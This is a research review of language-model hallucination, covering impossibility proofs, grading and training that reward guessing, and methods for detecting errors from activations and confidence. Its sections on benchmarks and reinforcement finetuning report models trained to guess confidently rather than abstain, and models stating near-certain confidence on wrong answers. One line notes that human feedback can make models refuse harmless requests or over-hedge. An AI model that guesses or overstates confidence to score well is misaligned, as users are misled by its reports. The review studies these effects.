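*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) replaces this all-or-nothing measure with a rate. It proves that for every rate of hallucination, there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but not at a lower one. A similar result holds for each combination of hallucination rate and breadth. These results show that a minimum rate above zero is possible in principle, but they don't establish which collection, if any, resembles the facts people ask about.

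The premise that matters most for training is that the model sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid, it can eventually achieve both consistency and breadth for every collection on a countable list. They take this as a reason to use human feedback in post-training. By this reasoning, feedback that identifies false statements could remove the original difficulty, but retrieving more true documents would not. With both kinds of labeled examples, the chance of falling short shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The rate depends on the distribution the examples come from, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine in advance how many are enough.

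### Four properties that conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks at how a model combines what its parts know. The paper treats these parts, such as attention heads (components that pick out relevant pieces of the input), as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

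- **Truthfulness:** no part benefits from misreporting what it knows.
- **Information conservation:** the credits and charges for the parts' contributions add up to zero, so that the answer contains nothing beyond what the parts supplied.
- **Participation:** every part with relevant knowledge does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

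Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can have all four properties when the parts compete over a relevant fact that they all hold. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, by which the payments in an auction of this kind cannot sum to zero if they also make honest bidding worthwhile and lead to the best outcome.

Two further versions of the result replace the auction, one with probabilities and the other with the arithmetic of a transformer. As an example of the first, suppose two parts of a model give the word that comes next probabilities of 90% and 50%, and the model averages them to 70%. On the usual logarithmic scale, the loss at 70% is 0.357, which is lower than the average of the two separate losses, 0.399. Karpowicz interprets such a gap as confidence that the parts did not supply. There would be no gap if both parts had given 70%.

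Excess confidence in this sense is not the same as a false statement, and Karpowicz states plainly that the theorem does not prove an answer incorrect. In the transformer version, the size of the gap depends on how one divides the model into parts, although the model's output stays the same. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of factual errors.

One of the paper's examples shows how little its proof rules out. A model has information that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it has no information about the outcome. If asked how the talks ended, it could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%. It could also refuse to answer, which would withhold the information it has. Or it could describe the talks and say that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer unsatisfying. But the answer fully meets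 the standard of avoiding false statements, and it includes all the relevant information the model has.

Giving the model documents does not by itself remove the conflict, because the model's parts may still compete over the same facts. But it does make it possible to check whether an answer follows from the documents. Karpowicz proves that a program can do this under certain conditions, though an answer that passes can still be false if the documents are wrong.

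Karpowicz also summarises *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), which shows that an automated detector cannot learn to recognise hallucinations from correct examples alone, but can once experts supply labelled errors. Labelled errors make the same difference to the trade-off between breadth and validity.

### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the diagonal proof. Xu objects that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in principle include them all. Xu also objects that the proof allows only one correct output per input, although many sentences can express the same answer.

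Bowen Xu's own argument is philosophical and starts from the "open world" assumption that an intelligent system faces unlimited time, space and tasks, so its past experience may not fit the future. The standard illustration is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which gets its food at the same time every day and concludes that this will continue. The farmer then kills it. Xu also draws on the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning. Without some assumption about the cases a system will meet, nobody can show that one way of generalising from the training data is better than another.

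Bowen Xu therefore divides hallucinations into two kinds. In false memorisation, a model contradicts a fact in its training data. Developers can in principle correct these errors because the training data is finite. In false generalisation, a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu considers only this second kind inevitable. If a country's capital has moved since the model was trained and the model names the old one, Xu classes the error as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination.

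Bowen Xu argues against having the model say "I don't know" in new cases, because it would then be little more than a database. If we tell a model that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, we expect it to work out 1 × 2 even if it has never seen that question. Adding a second model to catch errors doesn't solve the problem either, because it also has to generalise to new cases.

The arithmetic example supports the argument poorly because the answer follows with certainty from what the model was told. A model could answer such questions and abstain when it would have to extrapolate from a pattern that might not hold. Bowen Xu says in the same paper that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know". The disagreement is therefore about how much usefulness a model would lose by abstaining, and the argument includes no figures on that.

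The open-world assumption supports the claim that no finite training set can guarantee correct answers to every future question. This doesn't mean that a model is certain to make errors, or establish how often it would make them, and the error rate could be very low. Web search would help with facts that change after training, but the argument would still apply because a model also has to generalise when it reads a new document.

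### A machine that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their machine has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that are in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the machine never makes a false statement.

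None of the proofs contradicts this. The diagonal construction can make the machine fail only by counting "I don't know" as an error or by changing the truth so that the database is wrong. The machine is valid but has very little breadth. The lower bound for base models does not apply to it, because it is not built to match the distribution of ordinary text. The open-world argument has more force here, since someone has to keep the database up to date. But answers from outdated entries are not hallucinations by Bowen Xu's definition.

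The machine is still far less useful than a chatbot, because it can answer only what someone has put in its database or what its calculator can work out.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth function on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. That function cannot be computable, because a model that computed it would make no errors. But they argue that the number of inputs on which a model fails matters less than the probability of receiving such an input.

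An infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can fall below any chosen level, whatever the truth function is. Their proof has three conditions:

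- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. They allow several acceptable answers to one question.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- There is enough training data. To say in advance how much is enough, one also needs to know something about how long users' inputs tend to be.

The proof uses a deliberately crude learner called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question in its training data with an answer, repeats that answer if the question comes up again, and otherwise outputs nothing. Very long questions are rare, and with enough data nearly all the shorter questions people are likely to ask will be stored. The chance that the learner gets a question it has not stored therefore shrinks towards zero as the training data grows.

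The theorem has no special rule for abstention, so an empty output is an error unless the truth function happens to accept it. If we instead treat the empty output as "I don't know", the Rote Memorizer becomes much like the machine that Kalai and colleagues describe, with the training data as its database. It then makes no false statements with any amount of data, and the theorem shows that its coverage approaches 100% as the data grows. Its shortfall in coverage is the probability of meeting an unseen question, which is the same kind of quantity that the singleton rate estimates.

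The amount of data needed is enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and "What is the capital of France?" is longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues prove that if a learner can assume nothing about language, the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with input length. With too little data, any such learner will have an expected error rate of at least 50% for some truth function and some distribution of questions.

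They don't conclude that real models need this much data. They aim to show that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, including the limits on its computation, and not in the diagonal argument. We think they succeed. Bowen Xu accepts their result for a closed world but objects to the second condition, since users may ask about things the training data doesn't cover. Retrieval could relax that condition by adding new facts after training, if the documents are correct and the model reads them correctly.

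With a realistic amount of text, a model can reach useful coverage only by exploiting patterns in language and in facts, which the Rote Memorizer does not do. The theorem does not guarantee that the answers a model infers from such patterns will be right, or that the model will recognise the wrong ones.

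## Experiments on how later training encourages guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, yet assistants often guess. Researchers have proposed three causes. Developers may train models, or choose between them, using scores that reward guessing. The people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident prose. And fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, may teach a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining. Controlled experiments support the first and third explanations, at least in small models. The second rests mostly on inference.

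### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI give a short proof that abstaining never gives a model the highest expected score under binary grading, where wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0. Suppose a question has a finite number of plausible answers and the grader will mark at least one of them correct. Each answer has some probability of being correct, given what the model has learned. Those probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above 0. Giving that answer scores more than 0 points on average, while abstaining always scores 0.

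The example model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If it instead guessed on those 20, with a 10% chance of being right each time, its expected accuracy would rise from 60% to 62%, and its expected number of wrong answers would rise from 20 to 38. It would score higher on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

The proof also covers models with web search, since guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. It does not cover questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". For example, in one test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model has to answer who probably planted the bomb.

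A model may not learn the optimal strategy, so the proof doesn't show how much binary grading affects real models. Binary grading can shape a model directly if developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. If they use it only to test finished models, it can still influence which version they release and what they improve next. OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that they motivate developers to build models that guess.

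### How leading benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in June 2025. They took eight from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, for example, a reply that admits uncertainty scores the same as a software fix that doesn't work.

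The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under the marking instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the instructions and do not report scores for abstentions.

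Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination either. A model could give a wrong answer to every question, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero.

Several of the nine benchmarks test mathematics, programming or instruction following. They could encourage a model to invent birthdays only if learning to guess on one kind of task makes it more likely to guess on others.

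The audit describes the rules as of June 2025, and some benchmarks may have changed their scoring since then. The complaint is still in the title of the *Nature* version of the paper, published in May 2026. AA-Omniscience, a new test from Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues think new tests like it will have little effect while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want the existing benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the instructions.

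OpenAI illustrates the problem with the two models mentioned earlier, which had nearly equal accuracy but very different shares of wrong answers. The models' full results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, also include how often each model abstained.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Error rate among answers | 76% | 54% |

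The last row, calculated from the other three, shows that gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, was still wrong on more than half the questions it answered, although abstaining removed many of its errors.

The comparison can't show that grading caused the difference in guessing, because the two models come from different generations and may differ in many other ways. To test whether it did, researchers need to start with one model and change what its training rewards.

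### Reinforcement learning that never rewards abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. But in the standard version of the training, every problem had an answer and the researchers used binary grading, so admitting ignorance never earned a reward.

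The researchers then tested the models on problems that have no answer, some of which they had made by removing a detail from a solvable problem. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the numbers started at 1. Without that detail, there is no way to tell which number was erased, but a model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

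All four models refused to answer less often after training on mathematics. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 0% or 1%. Refusals also fell on SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The training therefore made the models more willing to guess about facts too, and the argument about benchmarks requires this kind of spread from one subject to another. The models rarely refused even before training, with average rates of at most about 20%.

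Shi and colleagues also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after the original training. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. Both versions had gone through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the guessing. The difference came from the problems in the training set and the responses that earned the reward. But the smallest model barely changed, refusing only 4% of the unanswerable word problems after the altered training.

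This is good evidence that binary rewards can cause guessing, but a problem with no answer differs from a question whose answer the model doesn't know. Shi and colleagues also tested accuracy only on mathematics. With the altered training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the SelfAware questions, but a model that refused nearly every factual question would have done as well. The automatic scoring counted a response as a refusal only if it used the exact words "I don't know" in the required format, so it missed answers that explained the problem in other words.

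It is unclear how large this effect is in current reasoning models, which are much bigger and go through more varied training. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) starts from the hallucination tax, but its main experiment tests a remedy on a model with 3 billion parameters. The remedy rewards the model for abstaining and for explaining what information is missing.

Evidence on whether reasoning training in general increases hallucination is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report on its o3 and o4-mini models as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5 hallucinates less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons. Reasoning models also differ widely in how often they abstain. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before answering, but one abstained on 1% of the questions and the other on 52%.

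### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training changes a model's confidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and recorded the probability the model gave to each question's four options. The researchers sorted these probabilities into bands and checked how often the options in each band were correct. The probabilities closely matched the share of correct options before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards.

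The plots compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't show which part made calibration worse. They also concern the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. A model can become less calibrated in this sense and still make fewer false statements. According to the same report, GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with common misconceptions, improved greatly after reinforcement learning.

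In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from single letters to written answers. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 70% of the answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%.

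The experiments tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model answered in a single word, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one Kalai and colleagues use for pretraining, in which a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. They add that pretraining should find the adjustment only if it is easy to learn, which requires the model to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. Reasoning makes that prediction hard, because the model works out the answer along the way. Reinforcement learning optimizes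 a different objective, so it puts no comparable pressure on the model to stay calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument in full and support the others with experiments and weaker theorems.

Not every kind of later training has this effect. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares calibration before and after fine-tuning in models that process both images and text, and finds no consistent change across nine sets of questions.

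### The preference for confident prose

Many developers use a form of reinforcement learning in which people compare pairs of answers. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer "1912" to "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912", the assistant will probably learn to drop the hedge even when it is unsure.

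This would help explain why GPT-4 lost its calibration, but so would other parts of its post-training. Shi and colleagues also suggest that preference data may contain too few refusals or reward them too little. In their own experiment, however, a fixed rule scored every answer, without human ratings. Training can therefore make a model guess more without a preference for confidence, although such a preference could add to the effect.

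Human feedback can also make models too cautious. *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that models trained this way may refuse harmless requests or hedge too much. The effect probably depends on what raters see and what instructions they follow. For example, raters may reward a confident answer with the wrong date if they can't check it, but penalize it if they know the right one.

There is some evidence that automatic graders have biases of their own. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which language models marked long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems as correct. Such grading could reward bluffing, but the finding is about the length of answers, not confident wording.

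To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could show raters or a reward model confident and hedged versions of the same claim and compare the scores. They could then train two copies of an assistant, one with a correction for any bias they found and one without. The calibration studies and the experiment by Shi and colleagues include neither step, so they can't establish how much of an assistant's overconfidence comes from the wording people prefer.

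### Teaching facts that the model lacks

Fine-tuning data often contains answers written by people, who know things the model does not. Training a model to give someone's birthplace when it did not learn that fact in pretraining may teach it a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They divided the rest by how reliably the model got them right.

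They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of facts, each set drawn from one group, and tested them on other questions. They stopped training some copies when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and trained others for 50 passes. The last two columns cover only test questions for which the base model's most likely answer had been right every time.

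| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on all questions, early stop | Accuracy on all questions, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, early stop | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
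| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably. It had learned the answers in pretraining, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the errors.

Another comparison shows that unknown facts can do harm, beyond taking the place of better examples. Gekhman and colleagues mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions, then removed the unknown ones and trained again on the smaller sets. When training stopped early, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes through the data, the models trained on the smaller sets did better, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts removed.

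Timing matters because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stop it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but few of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the relationship for mixed training sets with a fitted equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and *U* is the corresponding share of unknown facts. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts would therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. For example, training on where places are located could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

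The experiment used one model and questions with short answers, and it measured accuracy instead of counting hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues cite supporting work by Ren and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions with multiple-choice questions. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that a model fine-tuned on answers written using retrieved documents was less factual than one fine-tuned on answers from the model's own memory. Accurate training answers can therefore make a model less factual if they contain facts that are new to it.

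Two further findings suggest how the damage spreads. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that a model becomes more likely to produce names it has learned as new answers, even in unrelated contexts.

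If models imitate responses in this way, changing the response attached to unknown facts should change what they do. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with a training set in which the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, and they replaced those answers with "I don't know". When trained on the original answers and stopped early, the model attempted every test question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. With the replacements, it attempted 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is about 36% right and 22% wrong among all questions.

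Wrong answers therefore fell by 35 percentage points and right answers by 7. Longer training reduced overall accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8% with the original answers, but with the corrected answers it did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model attempted. The questions were the same in both versions, so the harm came from training the model to state answers it did not know. Even with the corrected answers, the model was wrong on more than a third of the questions it attempted.

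Developers can also avoid much of the harm by stopping fine-tuning early or removing facts the model doesn't know from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to match what the model had learned in pretraining. To remove or relabel unknown facts, developers must find out what a model knows before they fine-tune it. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to do this for one dataset of short questions, and they expect the method to need changes before it can handle longer answers.

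## Evidence from inside models about what they know

The model that Gekhman and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" was still wrong on more than a third of the questions it attempted. Training can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if something in the model differs between the answers it has learned and those it makes up. Researchers have looked for this difference in a model's statements about its answers, how much its answers vary, and its network's activity.

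Many of these studies score a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC despite being very badly calibrated.

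### Asking the model whether it is right

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability it gave to "True" as a measure of its confidence, which they called P(True). This measure worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question.

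"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. The models could partly do this on new kinds of task, but they had trouble staying calibrated.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, don't ask the model for its confidence at all. They ask the same question ten times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They group the answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues later did. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If the groups contain shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the ten answers, the semantic entropy is

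−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose the question is where a certain chemist was born, and the right answer is Vienna. The table gives four possible outcomes.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Vienna | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
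| 6 Vienna, 3 Graz, 1 Linz | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| 10 different towns | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| 10 Graz | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

A system that abstains above 0.5 would give no answer in the second and third cases, even though its answer in the second is right six times out of ten. In the last case it would wrongly answer "Graz", because the method doesn't separate consistent errors from consistent correct answers.

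Grouping by meaning matters because ten differently worded versions of "Vienna" would otherwise score 2.30, the same as ten different towns. But the grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

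Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now several years old. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but are unaware of this knowledge. The variation in a model's answers contains information about its errors that is missing from the model's own assessment of those answers.

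The method targets errors that change with the random seed, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. In their example, a model sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call this a semantic illusion, because the model gives the right answer in another sample. They use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite case.

### Reading the network's activity

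As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Running a probe takes much less computation than generating ten samples, but the method requires labelled examples and access to the inside of the model.

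Probing also tends to fail on unfamiliar material. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues included in their comparison did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this across six subjects, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They built on Gao and colleagues' finding that fewer than 0.1% of the units in certain layers could be used to predict hallucinations, and that turning the activity of these units up or down changed how often the model hallucinated.

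Detectors built from such units had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, which is little better than chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single signature across subjects. But the task also changes with the subject. The model has to classify the sentiment of a phrase in the financial test, make a judgement in the moral test and check for security flaws in the programming test, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A detector may have failed because the task changed, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of a change in subject.

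*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that the average activations for hallucinated and sound text differ by a shift in one direction, which accounts for most of what a probe can detect. The direction varies by subject, so a probe needs a small number of new examples for each. Detection on paired examples reached an AUROC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the direction learned from those pairs to text the model had generated itself, the AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly below the chance level of 0.5.

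That drop makes it unclear what high-scoring probes detect. If a probe's true and false training examples also differ in wording or style, it can learn those differences instead of truth. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes such surface artefacts as pervasive in popular test collections. *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it detects unsupported answers from the activations of a second model that did not write them. Such a probe can be useful to a developer, but its success can't come from the first model's knowledge of its own limits. The study did not run the same test on the first model's activations, so it doesn't show whether they contain extra information about that model's errors.

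### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Better evidence of self-knowledge comes from changing a model's activations and observing how its answers change. Ferrando et al. (2024) found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a person or a film. By changing the activations along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about people it normally recognises.

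In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one thing, such as a sport or a person's name. They then tracked how the features affected one another and the next word.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. But when the researchers removed the chat format and had it continue the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names make this group more active. For Michael Jordan, features linked to his name activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball".

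To test this account, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, the model sometimes responded as if it was unsure. But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers therefore think they have found only part of the mechanism.

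The circuit also suggests how a hallucination can start. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

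This signal tracks whether a name is familiar, while answering the question correctly depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact about the person. Familiarity is a useful guide because the two usually go together, but it misleads when the model recognizes a name and has learned few facts about the person. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one model that is now old, though it does establish that an internal signal affected whether the model answered in those cases.

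### Errors made with high certainty

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, with no sign of doubt. Farquhar acknowledged this limit of semantic entropy in a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a short passage before each question and kept the cases where the model now answered incorrectly. In one version of the passage, a child asks for help with a school project. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

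Between 10% and 40% of the errors lay on the certain side of the cut-off. For one model, Mistral-7B, the confident errors under two different passages overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they were not just noise. Confident errors also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters. Assistants showed higher certainty in their errors than the base models did, which is consistent with the loss of calibration after post-training. A system that abstains only when certainty is low would still give all of these wrong answers.

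The percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Simhi and colleagues chose the passages to provoke errors. In the second passage, Alice is a smarter student than Bob, and Bob is answering on a test where guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model that answers wrongly may be imitating a weaker student. This objection does not apply to the version with the child, which also produced confident errors.

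A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used steering to check whether the model really had the right answers. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations to push its output in some direction, and it should not produce an answer the model has never learned. It reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had passed the knowledge test and by less than 8% where it had failed. A probe trained specifically on the confident errors beat general methods, but only by 1 to 5%.

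Confident errors of this kind can be detected, since the model answers correctly when the question comes without the passage. Sampling ten answers to one prompt misses them, but asking the question in several different ways might catch them, as with the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of the leading commercial models, so most recent evidence on them comes from asking the models to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Picking one of four options at random and stating 25% gives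 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but accuracy alone doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's result. It was right on 82.7% of the questions, and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its lower score means that its confidence was higher, on average, for the questions it got right than for those it got wrong.

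A quarter of the questions had answers that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models tended to state 25% confidence on these, which shows that they can recognise a hopeless question. This is easier than noticing a gap in what they have learned, because they can recognise a hopeless question from its wording. A question about a birthday looks the same whether or not the training data contained the date.

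Other results from 2026 are worse. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. When the evidence was buried, 118 of its answers fell in that range, with an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81.4% of them were right. The wrong answers, about 22 of them, had nearly the same stated confidence as the 96 right ones. Only one of its five answers between 60% and 89% was right, so lower confidence may have indicated a likely error, but the model rarely reported it. Claude Fable 5's confidence ratings were spread more widely across the scale.

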